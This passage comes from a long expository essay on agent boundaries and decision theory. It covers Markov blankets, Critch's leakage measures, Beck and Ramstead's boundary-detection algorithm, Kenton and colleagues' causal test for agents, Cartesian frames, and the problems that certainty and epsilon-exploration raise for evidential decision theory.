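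Bruineberg and colleagues don't find the membrane surprising, since the forces in the simulation work only at short range. They also ask why the network includes the electrochemical forces but leaves out the Newtonian ones. Their main objection is that Friston attributes a property of the network to the soup. They call this the reification fallacy, treating something abstract as if it were concrete. They propose the name "Pearl blankets" for blankets in a model and "Friston blankets" for blankets meant to be borders in the world. Other writers have gone further in Friston's direction. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy holds that if an agent's Markov blanket breaks down, the agent disappears.

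The charge rests on how much a blanket depends on the modeler's choices. The modeler must first choose an internal node, and a different choice gives a different blanket. The blanket also depends on the model's level of detail. A hammer acts on spinal neurons by stretching a tendon and a muscle, which send a signal to the spine. In a model that includes these steps, the hammer is no longer next to the neurons, and one can nearly always add a cause that is closer still. Even when the model is settled, the blanket may not match the agent's boundary. The hammer is in the blanket of the patient's motor command, though nobody thinks it is part of the patient.

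Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that treating a blanket as a real border requires additional premises about the world, and that these premises then provide the justification that the mathematics seemed to provide. This seems right about the soup. The objection is less damaging for an agent that only needs to divide up the variables in its own model, because a Pearl blanket is such a division. But the agent then has to decide which model to use, a choice previously left to the modeler.

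*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with about 35 commentaries. One of them replies that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to think that boundaries are mere tools. This reply has some merit. A surgeon who excludes a worker's tools from her boundary and an employer who includes them may both be right. For an agent deciding what to do, however, the choice of boundary determines what stays fixed when the action changes. The chess player got a 70% chance of a surprise using one boundary and no chance using another. Even if both boundaries are legitimate, she needs a reason to use one of them for this decision.

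### Loops and memory

Markov blankets come from graphs without loops or time. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, object that an organism and its environment change each other in a loop, and neither settles into equilibrium. They argue that these interactions couple the organism to its environment so pervasively that Markov blankets are highly unusual.

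Memory alone can produce a problem of this kind. Suppose the coin stays as it landed and the sensor reads it twice, making independent errors. The inner state copied the first reading, again correctly with probability 0.9, and has kept it. Someone who knows only the second reading expects the inner state to match that reading with probability 0.756. If he also knows the coin, he expects the inner state to match the coin with probability 0.82. The conditional mutual information is $h(0.756) - h(0.82)$, or 0.12 bits. This is about 75 times the figure for the 5% leak, even though all the inner state's information about the coin came through the sensor.

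The figure returns to zero for someone who knows both readings. Beck and Ramstead (2025) generalize this solution in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. They accept that a system whose inside and outside never interact directly usually doesn't settle into a distribution with a blanket. Given the boundary's whole history, though, the inside and outside are independent. This answers Aguilera and Buckley's objection for systems with no direct interaction, but it requires a much larger blanket. An agent smaller than its world may not be able to store its boundary's whole history.

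### Critch's measures of leakage

The researcher Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, deals with memory differently. He treats the world as a sequence of complete states, each of which depends only on the one before. He splits each state into the environment $E$, the inside or viscera $V$, and a boundary with an active part $A$, which the inside mostly controls, and a passive part $P$, which the environment mostly controls. Then he measures what crosses the boundary in each direction at each step:

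$$\text{Infiltration} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfiltration} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \,\big|\, A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

Agg combines the steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is the information the environment gives about the agent's next state and action, beyond what the agent's present state and boundary already give. Because $V_t$ is already given, a stored reading doesn't count as a leak, but the direct copying in the coin example does. If the coin and sensor make up one step and the inner state the next, infiltration is the same 0.0016 bits as before.

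Critch expects real boundaries to be approximate. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of his proposal, mentions viruses, which get in without going through the senses, and brain waves, which get out without the person doing anything. It also suggests that people work to keep such leaks small. Critch similarly defines a living system as a part of the world that maintains its own boundary by making decisions. Making decisions here means that some rule predicts $V_{t+1}$ and $A_{t+1}$ well from $V_t$, $A_t$ and $P_t$ alone. A rule can do this perfectly only if infiltration is zero.

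The two measures depend on a probability distribution over histories of the world. If the distribution assigns zero probability to viruses, a body with no defenses against them has a perfect boundary. We therefore have to decide what an organism might encounter before we can say how good its boundary is.

Critch lists counterfactuals in decision theory among the problems that a definition of boundaries should help with. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, neither twin can influence the other, so his measures of infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, although the twins' choices match. Each twin therefore has a perfect boundary, but this doesn't settle whether a twin who supposes that she defects should suppose that the other defects too. Critch observes that an agent using functional decision theory in effect draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function.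 In his view, this moves the question of where to draw boundaries from physical space to the space of possible algorithms, where it remains open.

### An agent that moves

In 2023 Demski argued that Markov blankets could not be the boundaries of agents, because agents move. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a summary that Demski commented on in draft, illustrates the argument with a grasshopper that may hop left or right, depending on what it senses. The example uses a Bayesian network with a node for the physical properties of each small region of space at each moment. A Markov blanket is a set of nodes in this network, and the set must be the same whichever way the grasshopper hops. A blanket that encloses both landing places therefore also encloses some empty air, while one that encloses only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be no longer contains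 it after the first hop.

A modeler could avoid this by giving the grasshopper its own node, wherever it happens to be, but to do that he must first find the agent without using a blanket.

John Wentworth, who writes on the forum LessWrong, replied that Demski's argument works only against what he called structural blankets, which are sets of nodes in a graph. The definition in terms of independence allows any random variable to serve as a blanket, including a complicated function of many nodes. "The temperature at the grasshopper's surface" is such a function. The same function takes its value from regions on the left if the grasshopper hops left, and from regions on the right if it hops right. Demski has since withdrawn the argument, and his post is now labeled "no longer endorsed".

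The exchange didn't settle how to locate the agent. Wentworth suggested that the simplest version of the idea lacks something, since anyone who knows which function is the blanket presumably knows where the agent is. Demski disagreed, arguing that one can know that skin temperature, the light on the skin and so on form a blanket without knowing where the skin currently is. Demski is right that the modeler doesn't need the grasshopper's current position, but the modeler does need a rule that would pick out the grasshopper's surface from any arrangement of the regions. Independence alone doesn't provide that rule, because a great many other functions of the regions satisfy the same condition.

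Readers of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* raised the same difficulty. One objected that physics studies objects, not regions of space, so a good model would start with the grasshopper and treat its position as one of its properties. Another asked how an artificial system would locate those properties. A third, who thinks blankets are still the right building block, called handling things that move "tricky" and did not claim to have a full answer.

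Giving up structural blankets also makes it harder to tell the agent's inputs from its outputs. In a causal graph, the arrows between nodes indicate which is which. An arbitrary function of the nodes has no arrows of its own, so one would have to recover this information in some other way. Without it, an agent could hardly work out what its actions would do.

### Fitting a boundary to data

Beck and Ramstead have written an algorithm that looks for moving boundaries. Every element of a system has a Markov blanket at every moment, and the number of possible blankets grows very rapidly with the number of elements. Statistical independence alone doesn't determine which of them surround anything worth calling an object, so Beck and Ramstead add a principle of simplicity, which is that a good boundary allows a compact description of the whole system.

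1. The data are measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse. At every moment each element has a hidden label, which is environment, boundary or inside. Nobody supplies the labels. They are latent variables, which the algorithm infers along with everything else.

2. Labels can change, so an object can move or exchange matter with its surroundings. But an element can't go straight from environment to inside or back. It has to spend time in the boundary first, and the algorithm enforces this by setting the probability of a direct change to zero.

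3. A few large-scale variables summarize what each group of elements is doing: $e$ for the environment, $b$ for the boundary and $z$ for the inside. Each element's measurements depend only on the summary for its current label. The summaries change from step to step by a linear rule, which Possati displays as a matrix of blocks. With $x = (e, b, z)$, it is

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} A_{ee} & A_{eb} & 0 \\ A_{be} & A_{bb} & A_{bz} \\ 0 & A_{zb} & A_{zz} \end{pmatrix} x_t + \text{noise}$$

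   The zeros in the corners prevent the environment and the inside from affecting each other directly.

4. Computing the exact probabilities of all the labels, summaries and parameters together would be too hard, so the algorithm uses a variational approximation, which treats the three as independent of one another. It estimates the labels from the current summaries, then the summaries from the labels, and repeats. Then it updates the parameters and starts again. Each fit gets a score, the evidence lower bound, which is never higher than the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the data. The score favors models that fit well without being complicated. Beck and Ramstead ran the procedure at least ten times on each system and reported the run with the best score.

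Beck and Ramstead tested their algorithm on four simulated systems. The first was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks out a ball at the other. An older method that looks for a static blanket found one object, centered on the middle ball, however many balls were moving. The new algorithm most often labeled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. The boundary consisted of balls that were briefly moving fast during a collision, so most of the time it contained no balls. In the second most common solution, the still balls were the boundary, a ball swinging on one side was the object, and one swinging on the other side was the environment. Beck and Ramstead point out that people also see the toy in these two ways.

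The second system was a burning fuse, which matters because critics had offered flames as counterexamples to Markov blankets. For each of 200 simulated flames, the algorithm received fuel, oxidizer and temperature readings from 200 points along the fuse. It labeled the flame as the object and the front and back of the reaction zone as its boundary. When one flame went out, the object disappeared. Oddly, the summary of the environment tracked the flame's position better than the summary of the flame's interior, which mostly followed the release of heat. Some runs labeled the burned part of the fuse as the object, which is less sensible, but these runs scored lower.

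In the Lorenz attractor, a single point traces two loops and switches between them unpredictably. The algorithm labeled the point "object" on one loop, "environment" on the other and "boundary" in between. Because the system contains only this one point, Beck and Ramstead suggest reading the change of label as a change of phase. The last test was a collection of particles that forms something like a cell. The algorithm could use up to eleven objects and used five: the initial disorder, an early and a late form of the membrane, and a loose and a tight form of the nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels.

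The results are good evidence against the claim that blankets can't move, but weaker evidence that the systems have boundaries. The zeros in the matrix are there from the start, so the algorithm returns a division with a blanket whatever the data. If the inside and the environment interacted directly, as in the leaky coin example, the fit would be somewhat worse and the leak would end up in the noise or in the boundary. To test for a boundary, one would also have to fit a model without the zeros and compare the scores. Even then, the comparison would be between approximate fits, and each run can get stuck on a solution that is better only than its near neighbors.

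The modeler still decides what to measure, how many objects to allow and how many numbers each summary contains. The version that Beck and Ramstead tested assumes that change is linear and that the summaries don't affect how labels change. They say these two assumptions make it unreliable for prediction. They also say that a label has no metaphysical significance, and that a good one is simply useful for predicting and compressing data. Possati, who adapts the algorithm to product design, uses the object's purpose to choose between kinds of boundary when several fit the data equally well.

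Suppose, though, that the algorithm has found the right boundary and that it divides neatly into observations and actions. Beck and Ramstead show that the probabilities of the boundary's possible histories then determine the agent's policy, which is the probability of each action given earlier observations. By symmetry, they also determine the probability of each observation given earlier actions. An agent could use these to compare its options, but they are ordinary conditional probabilities, so they are undefined for any action the agent never takes.

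## Boundaries found by causal tests or chosen with a frame

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm can find the boundary of a flame, but few people would call a flame an agent. Statistical independence separates an inside from an outside without showing whether the inside does anything for a reason. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for agents by experiment instead. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would pick another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

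### Experiments on mechanisms

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right ($D$), which affects where it ends up ($X$), which affects whether it gets cheese ($U$). The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise.

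Each of these variables has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, which determines how the variable depends on its direct causes. $\tilde{X}$ is the slipperiness of the ice, $\tilde{U}$ is the rule for placing the cheese, and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule. Causal modelers usually assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, as in the surgery on equations described earlier. Kenton and colleagues drop that assumption because an agent's decision rule responds to other mechanisms.

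Picking the mouse up and putting it on the left in a single trial sets $X$. Changing the ice in every trial sets $\tilde{X}$, and the mouse can learn about that change and adapt to it. The search for agents relies on changes of the second sort, and has three steps:

1. Find the arrows. The experimenter holds all the variables fixed except two, varies one of the two, and draws an arrow if the other responds. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, or 0.70. Lowering $q$ to 0.1 reduces this to 0.30, so the mouse starts going left, and there is an arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$. Lowering $p$ to 0.25 has the same effect, so there is also an arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$. Lowering $p$ only to 0.6 would leave the chance at 0.58 and the mouse would keep going right, which is why the algorithm has to try every setting.

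2. Find out which arrows reflect something the agent wants for its own sake. These are called terminal arrows. An arrow from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{V}$ is terminal if $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$ when $W$ no longer affects anything else, but stops responding when $V$ no longer affects anything. The arrow from $\tilde{U}$ passes. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, and if the mouse slid about at random whatever it chose, it would have no reason to care where the cheese was. The arrow from $\tilde{X}$ fails, because if the mouse's position made no difference to its getting cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice.

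3. Label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility (something an agent values) if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism. The choice is therefore a decision, the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is neither. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

The result is a causal graph in which the decision has no equation, so one can substitute any decision rule and compute what would follow. Action counterfactuals require this substitution, and the experimenter didn't have to say in advance which variable was the action.

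Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right graph under five assumptions. Agents respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms. They break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch rules for no reason. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one decision and one utility. Finally, only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows running into them. The procedure never mistakes anything else for a decision because this last assumption rules out anything else that behaves like one.

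The assumption about groups fails in some ordinary cases. If a human and a robot assistant share a utility, the procedure labels them as a single agent. The procedure also labels a player's choice a chance event if that choice affects her own payoff only because another player adapts to her decision rule. This kind of effect is central to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds to how the agent decides.

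### What the experimenter has to supply

To run the test, someone must be able to measure and set every mechanism. Measuring the mouse's decision rule means watching the mouse over many trials (strictly, infinitely many) after it has finished learning. The system also needs a chance to find out about each change. If a heater started cooling the room, an installed thermostat would behave as before, so it isn't an agent on this definition. But if its designers had known about the heater, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Likewise, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the fixed policy it produces.

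The experimenter must also choose the variables. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. The labels depend on which of these three things the model includes:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
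| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer is an intermediate step in one model, a decision in another and a goal in a third. Kenton and colleagues find none of these unreasonable, because someone decided to make a particular kind of thermometer. They give advice on choosing variables but no algorithm for doing so.

The test can place the cut only among variables that somebody has already picked, and the chess player's two cuts show why this matters for action counterfactuals. Suppose a tournament starts giving a prize for opening with the queen's pawn, and she has time to adapt. If the model includes her disposition, the disposition responds to the prize, while the rule that she plays as she is disposed to stays the same. The test therefore labels the disposition as the decision, and with that cut she has no chance of surprising her opponent. If the model leaves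 her disposition out, the test labels her move as the decision, and her chance is 70% again.

She could run part of the test on herself by changing her incentives and seeing how her play changed. But this would take many games, and she may have to make an important decision only once.

### A matrix of options and worlds

The theory of Cartesian frames treats the line between agent and environment as something one may draw in many ways, and studies how the results are related. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set of possible worlds $W$ as

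$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

$A$ is the set of options for the agent, $E$ is the set of options for the environment, and $a \cdot e$ is the world that results from option $a$ in environment $e$. A small frame is easy to write as a matrix, with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's. Garrabrant (2020), in slides also titled *Cartesian Frames*, gives the example of someone who either carries an umbrella or doesn't, when it may rain or be sunny:

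| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | $ur$ | $us$ |
| No umbrella | $nr$ | $ns$ |

An agent can ensure a set of worlds if at least one row lies entirely inside the set, because choosing that row guarantees that the actual world is in the set. It can prevent a set if at least one row lies entirely outside it. Here the agent can ensure $\{ur, us\}$, $\{nr, ns\}$ and any larger set that contains one of these. It can prevent those two sets and any smaller set inside one of them. An agent controls a set if it can both ensure and prevent it. Here it controls only $\{ur, us\}$ and $\{nr, ns\}$, which means it controls whether it has an umbrella. It can't ensure $\{ur, ns\}$, the worlds in which it has an umbrella exactly when it needs one.

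By definition, an agent can observe a set $S$ if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that works like one of them when the world is in $S$ and like the other when it isn't. The umbrella carrier can't observe the weather, because neither row is "take the umbrella only if it rains". Adding that row and its opposite, "take the umbrella only if it's sunny", gives a carrier who sees the weather before choosing.

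Over the same four worlds, one can draw the boundary elsewhere. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) considers a bystander for whom the umbrella and the weather both belong to the environment, and an agent made up of the carrier and the weather together. One can also swap the rows and columns, so that the weather is the agent. There are 16 sets of worlds, counting the empty set and the set of all four, and they divide up as follows:

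| What counts as the agent | Rows × columns | Sets it controls | Sets it observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerless bystander | 1 × 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Umbrella carrier | 2 × 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Carrier who sees the weather | 4 × 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The weather | 2 × 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Carrier and weather together | 4 × 1 | 14 | 2 |

The bystander observes everything because it has only one option, so both branches of any conditional plan are the same and it can follow the plan trivially. The combined agent can observe only the empty set and the set of all four worlds, which carry no information. In general, as long as there is at least one environment, no agent can both control and observe the same set $S$. An agent that did both would have one option that ensures $S$ and another that prevents $S$, and it could combine them into the plan "if $S$, do what prevents $S$; if not, do what ensures it". Under that plan,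 $S$ would hold exactly when it didn't, which is a contradiction. An embedded agent that can predict its own action could run into the same contradiction by planning to do the opposite of whatever it predicts.

### Comparing frames

A morphism compares two frames over the same worlds. Let the first frame be $(A, E, \cdot)$ and the second $(B, F, \star)$. A morphism from the first to the second has two parts. One is a function $g$ that assigns an option in $B$ to each option in $A$, and the other is a function $h$ that assigns an environment in $E$ to each environment in $F$. Whichever $a$ and $f$ one picks, they must satisfy

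$$g(a) \star f = a \cdot h(f)$$

So $g$ translates the first agent's options into options for the second, $h$ translates the second environment into the first, and using either translation leads to the same world. Garrabrant takes the existence of a morphism to mean that the second agent is at least as strong as the first. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who can take a highway or a seaside road, then discovers a third road through the countryside. A morphism from her old frame to her new one matches each old road and each kind of weather with itself. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the new road leads to an outcome that the old frame doesn't contain.

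In the umbrella example, there is a morphism from the bystander to the carrier and one from the carrier to the combined agent, but none in the reverse directions. There is no morphism in either direction between the carrier and the weather, so neither is at least as strong as the other. The comparison therefore can't select a boundary by itself. Picking the strongest agent would give a bad answer, because over any set of worlds the strongest frame is the one whose agent simply chooses the world.

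Garrabrant and colleagues also define operations that move the boundary. Externalizing moves some of the agent's choices to the environment, and internalizing does the reverse. Externalizing the combined agent's choice of weather gives the carrier who sees the weather. Removing the two conditional plans, which amounts to committing not to use them, then gives the ordinary carrier. Someone who knows how two frames are related can therefore work out exactly what an agent gains or loses when the boundary moves.

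In Newcomb's problem, whether the agent controls what is in the opaque box depends on the choice of frame. Garrabrant and colleagues use a frame with two rows, for taking one box or both, and two columns, for a full or an empty opaque box. In that frame, the agent can't ensure that the box is full. But if the predictor is never wrong, one could also use a frame with a single column, where taking one box leads to the world with a full box and taking both leads to the world with an empty one. The agent then controls what is in the box. The theory describes both frames accurately without recommending either, although the first gives a good argument for taking both boxes and the second an even simpler argument for taking one.

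A Cartesian frame also assumes that the agent can freely choose any row. If an embedded agent's workings determine its choice, the rows it doesn't choose are suppositions of the kind a theory of counterfactuals is meant to explain. Garrabrant acknowledges this in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, where he presents the frame as a first-person perspective added to a description of all the possible worlds.

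### Agency relative to a frame

If every boundary depends on some choice, being an agent may itself be relative to that choice. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, defend this view. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behavior to pursue them. They argue that nobody can check for these four features without making a prior commitment about each:

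- A boundary between the agent and everything else. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it.
- A set of causal variables, to settle whether an action comes from inside the system. For this Abel and colleagues rely on the point that Kenton and colleagues make about choosing variables.
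- A principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves as if that were its goal, and one could describe a rock as trying to roll downhill.
- A standard for what counts as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts. It is not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

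The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later. They give good evidence that all four commitments allow more than one reasonable choice. They also call the choices arbitrary, but that stronger claim doesn't follow. Even if there are several reasonable ways to draw a boundary around a person with a stick, there may be good reasons to prefer one of them for a given purpose.

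Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system, and therefore not objective. But a quantity can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A train's speed depends on what it is measured against, and once that is settled, anyone with the right instruments will get the same answer. Similarly, once the variables and mechanisms in the causal test are fixed, experiments determine which variables are decisions, whatever the experimenter wants.

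Kagan and colleagues' alternative also seems to need a frame. They sort systems into those that simply react, those that have memory but process information by a fixed rule, and those whose rule changes with their own past activity. They hold that only the third kind can be agents. To apply this, one has to say where the rule ends and the memory begins. A program that learns by adjusting a list of numbers can be described either as having a changing rule, if the numbers are part of the rule, or as having a fixed rule for updating and using the numbers, if they are part of its memory.

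The footnote is right, though, that we can't say whether something is an agent until someone supplies a frame. This is awkward for an embedded agent, which was supposed to find its boundary without outside help.

### Whether a general procedure could find agents

The general problem of finding agents might take too long to solve, might be unsolvable by any algorithm, or might have no single correct answer. A faster computer would help only with the first of these difficulties, though people sometimes confuse them.

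The number of possible boundaries grows very fast. There are $2^n$ ways to label each of $n$ variables as agent or environment, and $3^n$ ways if a variable can also belong to a boundary between them. If a system may contain any number of separate parts, the count is the number of ways to partition the $n$ variables into groups, known as the Bell number:

| Variables | Agent or environment | With a boundary | Any number of groups |
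|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 3.5 billion | 52 trillion |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.8 × 10¹¹⁵ |

The causal test has a similar problem, though it doesn't go through all these divisions. With 20 variables that take two values each, ten of them mechanisms, finding the arrows takes up to 20 × 19 × 2¹⁸ comparisons, or about 100 million, and each comparison requires repeated experiments. Kenton and colleagues point out that more efficient methods exist, though they usually require further assumptions. A search with a huge number of candidates also needn't be slow. A navigation program quickly finds the shortest route across a large road network without trying all of the astronomically many routes.

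A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. The best-known general result of this kind is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it adapts to the world. For any program $H$, we can build a program $Q$ that receives a description of the mouse's world. If the description puts the cheese on the left, $Q$ runs $H$ until it stops and then outputs "go left". For any other description, $Q$ immediately outputs "go right". $Q$ therefore adapts, giving different answers for different worlds, exactly when $H$ stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program adapts could also always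 tell whether a program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

This leaves more room than it may seem to:

- An algorithm can still give correct answers for many programs, and admit that it doesn't know about the rest.
- It can confirm that a program adapts by running it on all the descriptions in parallel until two answers differ. What it can't do in general is confirm that a program doesn't adapt.
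- Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as whether it contains a particular planning routine, or to whether a program answers within a million steps.

The theorem also assumes that we know the program's inputs and outputs. It is about recognizing an agent after someone has drawn the boundary, so it does not help us decide where the boundary should go.

Undecidability does not arise for finite deterministic systems, because they eventually stop or repeat themselves. A machine with $n$ bits of memory and no outside input has at most $2^n$ states, so if it is still running after $2^n$ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. Waiting that long is impractical even for small machines, since 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Kenton and colleagues assume that each variable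 has finitely many possible values, so their algorithm always finishes if it is given the results of the experiments.

Neither difficulty explains the disagreement about the thermometer. That system has only three variables, so anyone could run the algorithm on paper, but the algorithm gives a different answer for each of the three models. Settling the disagreement would require a principle for choosing between frames, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might provide one.

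Predictive power alone isn't enough for an agent that has to make decisions. In a version of the smoking lesion where everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, a frame with a single column fits every observation. In that column, smoking leads to the world with the lesion and abstaining leads to the world without it. This frame rules out the two combinations that never occur, so it predicts better than a frame with separate columns for lesion and no lesion. But it implies that people control whether they have the lesion, which is false. The single-column frame for Newcomb's problem fits the observations equally well, and many people think it leads to the right choice in that case. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, would smoke but take only one box.

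An experiment on mechanisms could tell the two cases apart. If someone paid people to smoke, more of them would smoke but no more of them would have the lesion. If someone paid an agent enough to change how it decides in Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecasts would also change. An agent that faces such a choice only once has no record of such an experiment, so it has to infer what the result would be from its other knowledge.

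## Conditional probabilities for one's own actions

An agent might not need a boundary if it puts its own action into the same probability distribution as everything else and values each option by conditioning on it, as an EDT agent does. Nobody would have to choose a cut or a frame, because the action would be one more uncertain fact. This worked in the calculations for the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem, where every option had some probability, but it stops working when the agent knows what it will do.

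### Certainty about one's own action

Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem is certain that it will take the five-dollar bill. To value the other option, let $A$ be "the agent takes the ten" and $B$ be "the agent ends up with ten dollars". Then

$$P(B\,|\,A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

The conditional probability of $B$ given $A$ should be the number that gives $P(A \text{ and } B)$ when multiplied by $P(A)$. If both probabilities are zero, every number satisfies this condition, so the agent has nothing to compare with the five dollars.

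An agent could become certain of its action by reading its own source code. A Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including truths about what a deterministic program does with a given input. Demski and Garrabrant point out that even an agent that can't work out everything its code implies may still work out which action it will take.

People don't seem to have much trouble here. Someone who knows she will take the ten may have a strange idea of what taking the five would involve (perhaps she would have to be blind), but she still takes the ten. The worrying case is an agent that knows it will take the five, takes it, and can't discover its mistake because its ideas about taking the ten are absurd.

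One can avoid the division by treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace this approach to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who thought one could have a degree of belief in $q$ given $p$ without having one in $p$. The agent can then assign a value to taking the ten-dollar bill. But when $P(A)$ is zero, the ratio formula does not constrain that value, so the agent could just as consistently expect the bill to be worth nothing.

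### A small chance of acting differently

Perhaps no real agent is ever completely certain of what it will do, since its hardware might fail. Every action then has a nonzero probability, so the division that defines a conditional probability always gives an answer. Demski and Garrabrant use an example to show that the answer may be useless. An agent almost always takes the left of two paths, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditioning on going right therefore means assuming that the agent is insane, which would have many other bad consequences.

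In the discussion under Demski's forum post *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), Demski and a reader assign numbers to this case. The left path is worth 0 and the right path −10, and a cosmic ray lowers the value by a further 1,000. The chance of a ray is one in a million, and the chance that the agent goes right for some other reason is one in a billion. If a ray always sends the agent right, rays cause 99.9% of its trips to the right. Conditional on going right, the agent therefore expects about −10 − 999, or −1,009.

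Suppose instead that the right path is better and is worth +10. The agent still goes left, because it expects 10 − 999 = −989 from going right. It never finds out about the prize because it almost never goes right with working circuits. Its conditional probability is correct, since an onlooker who saw it go right should suspect a cosmic ray. But the agent wants to know what would happen if it chose the right path with working circuits, and the conditional probability mostly reflects cases where a cosmic ray made it go right.

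### Exploring at random

One remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with some small probability, epsilon, so that it tries every action. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to pick its path on one trip in a hundred. It now goes right by exploration on 0.5% of trips, so a ray causes only about one in 5,000 of its trips to the right. The expected loss from the ray falls to 0.2, the right path is worth 9.8, and the agent starts taking it.

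Exploration works only if the agent faces similar choices many times and can't tell when it is about to explore. An agent that could tell would treat exploration as a special case, and might not apply what it learned to its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest preventing this by having the agent take a different action if it becomes too sure of which one it will take.

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even if its exploration is unpredictable. In another of their examples, such an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if he could get away with it. If the agent steals only when it happens to explore, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing a single lapse. The agent then concludes from experience that stealing benefits it. But if it made stealing its normal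 behavior, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't hire it.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the predictor foresees the agent's settled choice but not its random departures from it. While the agent's settled choice is to take only the opaque box, it occasionally takes both and gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. It learns that taking both is better and makes that its settled choice. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty. Now the agent occasionally takes only the opaque box and gets nothing instead of $1,000, which seems to confirm that it was right to change.

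A random departure counts as an intervention, like the coin toss that picked the chess player's opening. So an agent that learns its conditional probabilities by exploring this way ends up with the values CDT would give it, even if it uses the EDT formula. Demski and Garrabrant observe that exploration goes wrong when something else in the environment behaves like the agent or has a good model of it.

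### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

So far the agent has had a probability for its own action while still deciding what to do. Some philosophers think it shouldn't, a view Isaac Levi summed up in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes the weak thesis that a deliberating agent never gives its options probability 0 or 1 from the strong thesis that it gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis would prevent the ratio that defines a conditional probability from being zero divided by zero, but the strong thesis would leave that ratio without a denominator.

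The arguments for the strong thesis start from betting. Philosophers often measure a person's credence (her degree of belief) by the highest price she would pay for a bet, divided by the prize. If she would pay up to $45 for a bet that wins $100 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.45. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for one's own acts. Suppose she can take the five-dollar bill or the ten, and someone offers her a bet that she will take the five:

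| Bet on taking the five | Price ÷ prize | If she bets and takes the five | If she takes the ten without betting |
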